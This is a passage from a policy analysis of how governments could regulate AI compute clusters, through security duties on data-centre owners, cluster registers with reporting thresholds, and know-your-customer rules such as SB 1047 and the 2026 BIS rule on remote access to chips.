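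But a company could comply with these laws without defending against the attackers in RAND's upper levels. The laws don't mention model weights or specify how well-resourced an attacker a site must withstand. An owner could reasonably argue that "proportionate" measures need only protect against criminals, particularly if the regulator mostly asks about outages.

### The conditions the United States never enforced

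The US government once wrote security conditions aimed at theft. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited exports of advanced chips to most countries. Under the rule's Data Center Validated End-User programme, a company could get advance approval to receive large numbers of chips abroad if it accepted certain conditions.

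The rule's security requirements relied on FedRAMP High, the US government's baseline for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and added conditions on physical security, staff and suppliers. The rule also placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time and set security conditions for storing them abroad.

Unlike the European and Asian laws, the Diffusion Rule attached its conditions to the chips. NIS2 and the UK bill regulate services in a territory, but a training run doesn't need to be near its users, so a developer can move it to a country without such rules. The Diffusion Rule's conditions would have applied even in countries with no security law of their own. They would not have covered an owner's clusters inside the United States, where many of the largest are.

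The conditions never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the announcement was not a final decision, and the Commerce Department confirmed that the rule would remain in the Code until the department finished the formal process.

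BIS formally rescinded the rule by issuing a new one, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Validated End-User programme ended with the old rule (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The new rule mainly concerns which foreign companies may use the computing power. No owner ever had to meet the 2025 conditions, so there is no record of what they would have cost or whether they would have stopped anyone.

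### Why an owner might spend too little

The main argument for binding owners is economic. If someone steals a model from a rented cluster, the owner loses some business and perhaps pays compensation. The developer loses much of the value of the model, and other people may suffer if the thief uses it to do harm. An owner that counts only its own losses will stop spending on security too early. It will buy a protective measure only if:

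cost of the measure < reduction in the chance of theft × the owner's loss from a theft

Suppose a security measure costs the owner $50 million and cuts the chance of a theft during the contract from 5% to 2%. If a theft would cost the owner $500 million, the measure is worth 3% of that to the owner, or $15 million, so the owner won't buy it alone. If the same theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the measure is worth another $60 million to the developer. The developer can then agree by contract to pay the owner between $35 million and $60 million for the measure, which leaves both better off without a law requiring it.

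Now suppose the measure costs $200 million. It is worth only $75 million to the two companies together, so neither will pay for it. If a theft would also do $10 billion of harm to everyone else, the measure saves the public another $300 million on average and is well worth its price. The companies still won't agree to it in a contract, because most of the benefit goes to people outside the contract.

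These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the case for a mandate has to be based on harm to outsiders, which the developer and the cluster owner have little reason to consider. The developer's loss, however large, is mostly something the two companies can negotiate themselves, since both are well advised.

A developer can filter requests to its model and ban customers who misuse it, but someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without these controls. The damage could be very large if the model helps with cyber-attacks. But if another company releases an equally capable model for anyone to download six months later, the theft gave the thief only a six-month start. The case for a mandate is therefore much stronger for the few most capable models than for clusters in general. There is also no good public data on how often attackers succeed in stealing weights, so nobody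 can fill in the formula with much confidence.

### What contracts and reputation can do

Contracts cover the developer's share of the loss only if the developer can tell good security from bad. It can demand audits, its own encryption keys and the right to inspect the site, but it will still struggle to check the firmware or whether the night staff are honest. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never discover a theft. If it does, it has to show that the thief got in through the owner's network and not with one of its own employees' passwords.

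Compensation is also limited, because standard cloud contracts usually cap what the provider owes, often at about a year's fees. With the largest customers, that cap might still be high enough to worry the owner. Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX was worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Tesla Mag, or $15 billion a year. A start-up that pays $10 million a year and trains something dangerous would have far less leverage. The security terms that large developers negotiate are mostly secret, so it is hard to know how much a law would add.

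How much a theft would hurt a cluster's owner also depends on the owner's other interests. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and would share in its losses. SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, so a theft would hurt it mainly through lost rent and a damaged reputation.

Reputation gives owners a strong reason to prevent outages, because customers notice within minutes when a cluster stops and remember it when the contract comes up for renewal. But customers rarely notice a quiet theft. Reputation also depends on customers being able to leave, and Anthropic's commitment to pay Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the machines would make leaving very expensive.

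Owners already have good commercial reasons to prevent interruption, which is also what the binding laws mostly address. They have weaker reasons to prevent theft, and the laws require less of them there. Extending the same laws to AI clusters would therefore do little about owners' weak incentive to prevent theft. The continuity laws may still be justified, since hospitals and water companies also depend on data centres and may have little bargaining power.

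### What a mandate would cost

The average significant cyber-attack in Britain costs over £190,000, and all of them together cost about £14.7 billion a year, according to government estimates cited in SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025). The same article cites an official estimate that one attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily raise government borrowing by more than £30 billion. These figures cover all sectors and mostly reflect disruption and ordinary crime, so they are of little use for estimating the value of preventing a theft of model weights.

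Estimates of the cost of securing an AI cluster are much harder to find. Guo and Tomlinson put no prices on their recommendations. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the cost of raising a large cluster from one RAND security level to the next, or of meeting the conditions of the Diffusion Rule.

Cluster rents give a rough sense of what security measures could cost. Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX was for $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 chips, or about $5.30 per chip per hour, including the associated equipment. At that rate, a 90-day run on 100,000 chips would cost about $1.1 billion. If extra encryption made the chips 5% slower, the run would cost about $57 million more. If security work delayed the opening of the whole 325,000-chip cluster by a month, the owner would lose $1.25 billion in rent.

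Delay could therefore easily cost more than the equipment. A rule that applied only to new sites would be cheaper, because the owner could plan shielding and separate networks before construction. Guo and Tomlinson also favour building security in from the start, partly because it lowers the cost of later repairs. But developers will probably train the most valuable models of the next few years partly on existing clusters. Some members of Singapore's parliament asked whether the government would help older data centres upgrade, and others asked whether the new rules would drive investment to neighbouring countries.

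### The risk of box-ticking

A mandate also needs to name a standard, and the existing ones suit AI data centres poorly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveyed the most widely used ones, including ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls. It looked for assumptions about how a system is built, where controls sit and what staff can see that do not hold in AI data centres. FedRAMP High draws its controls from SP 800-53, so if the Diffusion Rule had come into force, owners might have spent a great deal on certificates that had little to do with threats such as someone altering a checkpoint.

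Audits can lead owners with fixed budgets to spend on written policies rather than daily practice, because auditors can easily confirm that a policy exists but struggle to judge whether technicians follow it. A detailed list of controls also becomes outdated quickly when owners replace their hardware every few years.

A regulator could require owners to withstand a specified kind of attack and let them choose their own defences. RAND's security levels suit this approach because they are defined by the attacker's capabilities. To test a claim of level 3, the regulator could hire ten skilled people for several months, give them up to $1 million and see whether they can steal the model weights. Level 5 can't be tested this way, because nobody can commission a trial attack by 1,000 people with a billion dollars. The regulator would have to rely on expert review of design documents instead.

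The British government is also trying a reward through its voluntary Data Centre Covenant, published in October 2026 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, *Data centres*, 2026). Data centres that meet five tests can qualify as "strategic" and get help connecting to the electricity grid faster. The security test includes cyber standards above the baseline and sharing information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026).

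The offer could be worth a lot to an owner. According to Legal 500, Microsoft recently withdrew from a planned £2 billion AI data centre in Essex, reportedly after the network operator warned that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s. At the rent in the SpaceX deal, opening a cluster of that size one year earlier would bring in $15 billion, which would pay for many guards and encryption devices. The reward works only where power is scarce and the government controls the queue, and an owner that already has its connection has no reason to take part. The government also hasn't decided what counts as "strategic".

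## Requiring owners to report their clusters

A government that wants to regulate large clusters first needs to know where they are and who runs them. The United States came close to a general reporting duty between October 2023 and January 2025. It collected one round of reports and drafted a permanent rule that never took effect. More recent proposals mostly concern electricity, water and chip imports, which are only rough indicators of computing power.

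### The executive order of 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023, section 4.2). These covered companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, and anyone who might "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". Cluster owners had to report only that the cluster existed, where it was, and "the amount of total computing power available in each cluster".

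The Secretary could decide which clusters were large enough to count, and update that decision regularly. Until then, an interim definition applied to any set of machines that met three conditions:

- they were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- they were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s";
- their "theoretical maximum computing capacity" for training AI was 10^20 operations per second, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers.

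"Transitively" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even if they have no direct link.

The phrase "acquire, develop, or possess" could cover several companies at one site. At Abilene, Oracle acquired the chips, but a company that ran them day to day might also "possess" them. The government might then receive two reports on one cluster. That is a smaller problem than receiving none, which could happen if the formal owner is a financing vehicle with no technical staff.

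Biden's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information for studies of whether American industry can supply the national defence. BIS already used it to survey other industries. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Major developers and compute providers answered, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The large cloud companies would have been on BIS's list because they also build models, but a company that only rented out machines might have been left off.

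### What BIS proposed in 2024

BIS later described the survey as a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), its press release for a proposed permanent rule. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, and the public had a month to comment.

BIS kept the figure of 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. It also specified that companies should calculate computing speed "without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, and chipmakers often advertise the higher speed that results.

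The reporting duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It would therefore have covered a cluster abroad that an American company held directly, but it is less clear whether it would have covered one held through a subsidiary incorporated abroad.

An owner would have had to email BIS by the middle of January, April, July and October about any large cluster it was acquiring, developing or coming to possess, or planned to within six months. For example, an owner that expected to take over a cluster in September would have had to report it by 15 April. BIS would then have sent questions, and the owner would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. An owner with nothing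 more to report would still have had to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters.

BIS committed itself to asking about four topics, all concerning models: training activities, ownership and protection of weights, the results of safety tests, and other safety matters. It could have asked about other things too, but a company that owned a cluster and trained nothing might have answered "not applicable" to most of the list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, noticed this gap and asked BIS in its comment to add a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters.

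MIRI's own list of questions would make a register more detailed. Owners would report the type and number of chips in each cluster, the speed of the links between them, the site's power use, and any planned expansion. They would also report any hardware they had sold in the past six months and who had bought it, and estimate how much of the cluster's time went to training, inference and work unrelated to AI. MIRI also wanted operators to explain how they would shut a cluster down in an emergency. It cited a fire at a French data centre where turning off the electricity took three hours because the site had no universal cut-off.

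Companies also could not tell whether, after acquiring a cluster, they would have to describe it again every quarter for as long as they ran it, which might be years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked BIS to clarify this in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) suggested that an owner with no changes should only have to confirm that the cluster was still running. BIS had said it would allow a short notice of this kind, but it did not state this explicitly in the draft regulation.

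President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, so no owner ever had to file a quarterly report. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so BIS could perhaps have continued on its own authority, but it was no longer instructed to. BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn the rule, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as proposed but not enacted in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

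### How many chips reach the threshold

The threshold is a speed, so the number of chips that reach it depends on the speed of each chip:

number of chips = 10^20 ÷ peak operations per second per chip

An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it takes about 101,000 of them to reach 10^20 operations per second. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,500 are enough.

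The cluster threshold fits with a second threshold in the order, under which developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a cluster at the line achieves 40% of its peak speed, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

An owner therefore had to report a cluster if it could complete a reportable training run in about a month. A developer could still have to report a model trained on a cluster that the owner did not have to report. For example, a cluster of 25,000 H100s falls well below the reporting threshold for clusters even at 8-bit precision, but it could complete the same run at 16-bit precision in a little under four months.

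Neither the order nor the proposal specified the precision of the operations. This omission matters more with newer chips, which can also compute with 4-bit numbers. The table compares the H100 with Nvidia's B200, a chip from the later Blackwell generation that peaks at about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits.

| How the owner counts operations | H100s at the threshold | B200s at the threshold |
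|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 44,000 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 22,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 25,000 | 11,000 |
| 4-bit | Not available | 11,000 |

An owner of 30,000 B200s would exceed the reporting threshold at 8-bit precision but not at 16-bit. Because the threshold applies to computing power "for AI training", a precision that nobody trains with arguably shouldn't count. But developers have moved some of their training to lower precision over time, so whether a cluster must be reported could change even if its hardware doesn't. BIS removed one ambiguity by excluding sparsity and another by counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Counting the pair as one would have let an owner run a cluster twice as large without reporting it.

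BIS already had a better measure in its export rules: total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision, because the lower precision doubles the speed and halves the bit length. A threshold of 1.6 billion on this scale would equal about 101,000 H100s or 44,000 B200s, and owners couldn't move above or below it by choosing a different precision. A few chips are unusually fast at one precision, so BIS would still have to specify which score to use.

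Another problem is that a fixed threshold covers more clusters with each generation of faster chips. At 16-bit precision, reaching it takes fewer than half as many B200s as H100s. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's mid-2026 list all exceed it many times over. At 8-bit precision, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta has about 15 times the threshold computing power, and Colossus 2 has about 29 times. These multiples are roughly half as large at 16-bit precision. A developer that could use all of Colossus 2 for one job at 40% of its 8-bit peak would reach 10^26 operations in about a day.

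There seems to be no public count of all the clusters now above the reporting threshold, but power capacity allows a rough estimate. The other 94 sites that Epoch AI tracks average about 120 megawatts for computing, enough to supply about 84,000 H100s or considerably more computing power in newer chips. Dozens of them probably exceed the threshold at 8-bit precision, provided their machines share a fast enough network. In September 2024, BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The number of clusters to report has clearly grown since then, though the number of companies may not have grown much, because a few of them own most of the sites.

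Linked sites make a cluster even harder to define. Suppose an owner has 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres and measures their computing power at 16-bit precision. Under the executive order, neither site is large enough to report. Under the BIS proposal, the two form one reportable cluster if a fast enough network joins them. But BIS did not define "data center networking", so the owner could argue that a long-distance cable between two campuses doesn't count. BIS also didn't specify whether the 300 Gbit/s threshold applied to each link or to a server's links combined. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s links would exceed it only if the links were counted together.

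If the definition of a cluster is so broad that every fast link counts, a cloud company that connects all its campuses might report them as one cluster, and the government would learn little about any one campus. A rule could avoid this by requiring an entry for each site and a separate list of the links between sites.

### Electricity, water and chip imports

Legislators have since turned to things that are easier to measure. On 21 July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would remove a tax break for AI data centres and require large data centres to disclose their energy and water use.

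The disclosure duty would fall on the operator of any data centre with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it runs AI. Each year the operator would report, among other things:

- monthly water use and where the water comes from;
- monthly electricity use, peak demand and long-term power contracts;
- greenhouse gas emissions;
- the type and capacity of backup power, and the amount of fuel on site.

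Operators of new data centres would have to submit estimates at least 180 days before opening. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports, and confidentiality agreements could not prevent disclosure. Operators would face fines of up to $50,000 a day for negligently failing to report and $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report.

The bill does not require owners to report their chips or computing power. If a 25-megawatt site used all its electricity for H100s and their servers, it could run about 17,500 of them. Their combined computing power at 16-bit precision would be roughly a sixth of the executive order's threshold. The bill would therefore cover nearly every cluster that the order did, along with many smaller sites and ordinary data centres. A researcher could use the figures to estimate the computing power of a site that does little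 except AI, but could not use them to tell an AI cluster from a building full of web servers.

Other American proposals take a similar approach. An amendment on Senator Durbin's U.S. Senate website applies the same 25-megawatt threshold to annual energy and water reports to the states. California's AB 1577, one of the bills in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting*, would have the state's energy commission set up a reporting process for data centre owners.

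Malaysia's plan comes closer to a register of chips. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies planning data centres would have to disclose each centre's operator, its location and the number of GPUs they bring into the country (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). These rules would be part of a law that also requires companies to report their electricity use (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 have started operating.

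The aim is to stop smuggling. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to ship American ones out. After new smuggling allegations in November, the trade ministry had to check with customs whether any of the chips had left the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. With a register, officials could at least have compared the number of chips at a site with the number its operator had declared.

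Johari later narrowed the plan to chips that are subject to US export controls. The resulting register of computing power would be incomplete, because an owner could build a large cluster from other chips without declaring any of them. The government expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

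The government could roughly check the declarations against electricity use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, chips often draw less than their rated power, and processors, storage, networks and cooling add amounts that vary from site to site. A site drawing 20 megawatts would have about 16,700 H100s in use if each accounts for 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of everything else, but about 11,100 if each accounts for 1.8 kilowatts. Someone could therefore remove several thousand chips without it being evident from the meter reading. A site that declared 16,000 chips and drew only three megawatts would look suspicious, though the owner might truthfully reply that it had not installed them yet.

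Inspectors could settle the matter by counting chips and checking their serial numbers. The minister did not say whether the law would require serial numbers or inspections. The company required to report also may not have the information. A colocation operator, which rents out space and power for other companies' machines, may know little about those machines or who ultimately uses them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most operators had also signed confidentiality agreements with their customers.

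### What a government would do with the reports

Early warning is probably the best reason for a register. An owner knows it is building a very large cluster well before anyone trains a model there. The six-month outlook in the BIS proposal would have let officials ask about security while the owner could still change its plans. MIRI also argued that officials could use the data to identify critical infrastructure and anticipate developments in AI.

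BIS said, more narrowly, that it wanted to know how many American companies had, or planned to have, the hardware to develop advanced models. This would help it judge whether the defence industry would have access to such models and whether the government needed to encourage their development.

A register would also make other rules easier to enforce. If developers have to report large training runs, the government needs some way to notice those who don't, and a list of the places where such a run could happen narrows the search. The same list would show which companies should meet a security standard or identify their customers.

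Officials also need evidence to check the register against. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, proposed that chipmakers report large sales, cloud companies report the chips in their data centres, and developers report which hardware they had trained on. If a chipmaker reported selling 120,000 chips to a company that had registered only 100,000, officials could ask about the other 20,000. The company might have resold them, put them in storage or left them out of its report. Comparing sales with the register would work much better than comparing declarations with an electricity bill, but only while chipmakers or later sellers keep track of who buys the chips. Chaudhry also suggested that the government move towards chips that can verify their own location and use.

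### Burden and relevance

The trade associations mostly objected to the amount of work. BIS had estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. CCIA called this a vast underestimate, and the Software & Information Industry Association also considered it too low (SIIA, 2024). Both wanted reports once or twice a year. The Chamber of Commerce wanted them once a year, because companies would have to coordinate infrastructure staff, model developers, safety testers, lawyers and the people who forecast customers' demand.

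None of the three gave its own estimate of the hours. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low and each hour cost $200, the industry would spend about $10 million a year on reporting. A single 90-day run on 100,000 chips costs about $1.1 billion at the rent in the SpaceX deal. Most of the work would come from the questions about models, because a company that owns a cluster already knows where it is and how many chips it contains.

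Annual reports would be less work for owners but could quickly become outdated. At the recent pace of growth, the record for the largest site more than triples in a year. CCIA suggested a short confirmation when nothing has changed, which would remove most of the burden of quarterly reports. MIRI also wanted companies to report unexpected large training runs promptly, perhaps within a week, so that they could not wait until just after a report to start an undeclared run.

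A more basic objection is that computing power is a poor guide to risk. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that thresholds based on computing power might miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects.

MIRI supported the rule but agreed that the measure was imperfect. By its figures, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which cuts it by a factor of about 23 over three years. If that trend held from October 2023, when Biden signed the order, to October 2026, a model that would have needed 101,000 H100s then could now be trained in the same time with about 4,500. Developers can also improve a finished model considerably with relatively little extra training, or by letting it compute for longer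 before it answers. MIRI replied that nobody had a better measure and that BIS should update its thresholds regularly.

This objection is stronger against rules for models than against a register of clusters. A register would accurately record where large amounts of computing power are, even if some dangerous models came from smaller sites. But a cluster's absence from the register would not show that it is harmless. Lowering the threshold to 4,500 H100s would bring in many more owners, perhaps including universities and ordinary companies, and the government would learn nothing useful about advanced AI from most of the added reports. SIIA already worried that BIS would receive too much information to use well.

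### Legal authority

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, called the proposal an abuse of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era. But the Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and mentions studies of the industrial base, so BIS had a fairly good case for asking owners how much computing power they had. Critics had a better argument against a permanent quarterly duty with questions about safety tests, which looks more like regulation than an industry survey.

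No court ruled on the question. LawAI, an institute that studies the law of AI, read the public comments and thought a legal challenge was unlikely. It expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped the rule. Trump revoked the order a few months later, which showed how easily a president can end a duty that rests on an earlier president's instructions. A law passed by Congress would be harder to remove, and would let legislators state directly that they want a register of clusters and what it should contain.

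### Would a list help spies?

Several commenters worried about what would happen if the reports leaked. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held information and criticised the plan to collect reports by email. If companies sent an encrypted file in one email and its password in another, someone who broke into the mailbox would have both. CCIA also wanted a safer way to submit reports, and a promise that BIS would collect no more than it needed. The associations asked for an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests.

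BIS planned to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which prohibits publication unless the President decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national defence. That protects the reports from journalists and competitors, but it doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. The criticism of email was fair, and BIS could have addressed it by collecting the reports through a secure website. MIRI, which wanted far more data than BIS had proposed, accepted that a leak would be a serious security problem for data centres. It suggested storing the information in tiers, with the strictest protection for details such as cybersecurity measures and the location of weights.

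How much a thief would gain from the list depends on what is in it. A good deal about the largest sites is already public. Epoch AI publishes the location, owner, likely users and estimated power of 99 of them, working largely from satellite images, permits and company announcements. Construction and cooling equipment are visible from above, and permits for generators often give their capacity. For these sites, the three facts in the executive order would mainly give a thief more precise numbers. A site that Epoch AI puts at 1,000 megawatts could easily have anywhere from about 700 to 1,400.

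Officials can already study clusters through public data such as satellite images, which weakens the case for a minimal register. A register would still give them exact figures, advance notice of new clusters, and reports on machines in shared buildings that look ordinary from outside. Companies would also face legal consequences for giving false answers.

MIRI's longer list includes details that a satellite image doesn't show, such as which employees can reach the hardware, how an operator detects intruders and where someone could shut a cluster down. A central file with those details for every large American cluster would be very valuable to an attacker. Officials could keep them out of the register and have inspectors read them at the site. S.5054 creates a smaller risk of the same kind. It would publish each data centre's backup capacity and how much fuel it stores, which might help a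 saboteur more than the number of chips would.

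## Requiring owners to identify their customers

A register of clusters would let a government find the large machines but not the people using them. The owner is better placed to identify them because it has a contract with its customer and bills that company. Since 2023, American researchers and officials have made several attempts to give owners a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, meaning a legal duty to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. One of these attempts took effect in November 2026.

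### A scheme borrowed from banking

Before a bank opens an account for a company, it must establish who owns or controls that company. It then keeps records and reports suspicious transactions to the authorities. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar scheme for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records on them and report high-risk ones. The government would set this threshold with the industry's help and keep adjusting it so that it covered only the most advanced developers. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to hire people who could run the scheme and to persuade other countries to adopt it, since customers could otherwise avoid the checks by renting abroad.

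A provider can check an order against such a threshold before it signs the contract. Suppose a customer wants 50,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, the chips would perform:

50,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 10^26 FLOP

The provider can't tell from this that the customer will train one very large model, but it can tell that the customer could.

Egan and Heim hoped to give officials early warning of sudden advances in AI and to close a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. They thought rented chips were easier to control than sold ones. A seller can do very little about a chip once it has left the country, while a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend the service at any time.

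These aims require different information, though. Officials need to know about every very large customer, whatever its nationality, to get early warning, but they need to know about even fairly small customers from particular countries to enforce export controls.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The first federal attempt to require customer identification was Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers had been renting servers in the United States, attacking from them and disappearing before investigators could find out who they were. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models.

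The department combined the two in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024. It covered any American company that rents out basic computing resources, such as processing power or storage, on which customers run their own software. Each company would have needed a written programme for checking who its customers were. For foreign customers, it would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, contact details and the internet addresses from which they used the service. It would also have had to identify each customer's "beneficial owners", the people who own at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it.

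This part of the proposal had no threshold, so it applied even to free trials and to a foreigner renting one small server for a website. Cloud companies would also have had to ask every American customer enough questions to establish that they were American. The duty extended to foreign resellers, which buy capacity from an American company and sell it under their own name. The American company would have had to make sure its resellers ran the same checks, and to drop those that didn't.

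The duty to report training runs was much narrower. A company would have had 15 days to tell the department about a transaction with a foreign customer that could result in a large model with capabilities useful for cyber-attacks. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates of the run and the type of chip. The department left the exact technical conditions for later, and in the meantime Biden's order applied both its 10^26 threshold for models and its 10^20 threshold for clusters.

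The Commerce Department does not seem to have issued a final rule by December 2026. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he also ended its instruction to collect reports on training runs. Trump's 2021 order remains in force, so the department could still finish the part of the rule about customers' identities.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, came closer to the early-warning half of Egan and Heim's idea. The bill mostly regulated developers of very large models, but one section imposed duties on anyone who operated a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, whether or not they owned the chips.

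They applied whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Until 2027, that generally meant a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator would have had to have written procedures to:

- establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
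- check the information again before each later use on that scale;
- record the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the machines, with the date and time;
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources the customer was using to train or operate its models.

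SB 1047 applied to customers of any nationality, so an operator would have had to ask OpenAI and a company from Shanghai the same questions. The federal proposal would not have covered OpenAI. But SB 1047 did not require operators to send regular reports. The attorney general would have had to request the records, and would have needed some reason to do so.

The shutdown clause required operators to be able to stop a customer's training run but did not specify when they should. It also covered models that a customer was running for its users, so an operator hosting a popular chatbot would have needed a way to stop that too.

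The fines were small for companies of this size, at up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. Training a covered model costs a customer at least $100 million, so a first fine would have been at most 0.05% of that cost. Operators would probably have complied anyway, because a company collects most of the listed information before it lets a customer run up a $100 million bill.

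Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and said little about clusters. A year later, California passed SB 53, a law on advanced models that put duties on developers but not on the companies that rent them machines.

### Why BIS turned to rented chips

The rule that did take effect has a different purpose. Since October 2023, American export rules had prohibited the sale of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Few people in the industry thought this applied to renting chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there rented much of this computing power to Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

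In its announcement, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

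The rule added section 744.24 to the US export regulations. As an "interim final rule", it has applied since BIS published it on 19 November 2026, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

### Who needs a licence

BIS didn't order data centres to identify their customers. It made the supply of chips depend on whether they do. A company that sells or ships advanced chips now has to work through several questions before it delivers them:

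1. Is the hardware covered? Accelerators such as the H100 are, and so are the servers that contain them. A server made abroad still counts, even if the American chips are only a small part of its value.
2. Is the data centre outside the United States? Any foreign country counts, including close allies.
3. Does it serve customers from restricted countries? These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.
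4. Do those customers have, or will they have, access to more than 12 million TPP in total? TPP is short for total processing performance, BIS's usual measure of chip power.
5. Does the seller know this? In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely.

If all five answers are yes, the seller needs a licence from BIS, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply. BIS decides each application on its merits.

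If an operator in Japan rents 500 H100s to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese company, the total is about 7.9 million TPP, and the operator can still buy chips freely. If it then agrees to rent the same customer another 150 B200s, the total rises by 5.4 million to 13.3 million TPP, and its supplier needs a licence. As BIS worded the rule, the licence requirement seems to apply to every covered chip that goes to the data centre, including chips the operator plans to rent to a Japanese bank.

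The amounts also add up across customers. If sixteen unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 50 H100s in the same building, their total of 800 is over the limit even though each start-up is far below it.
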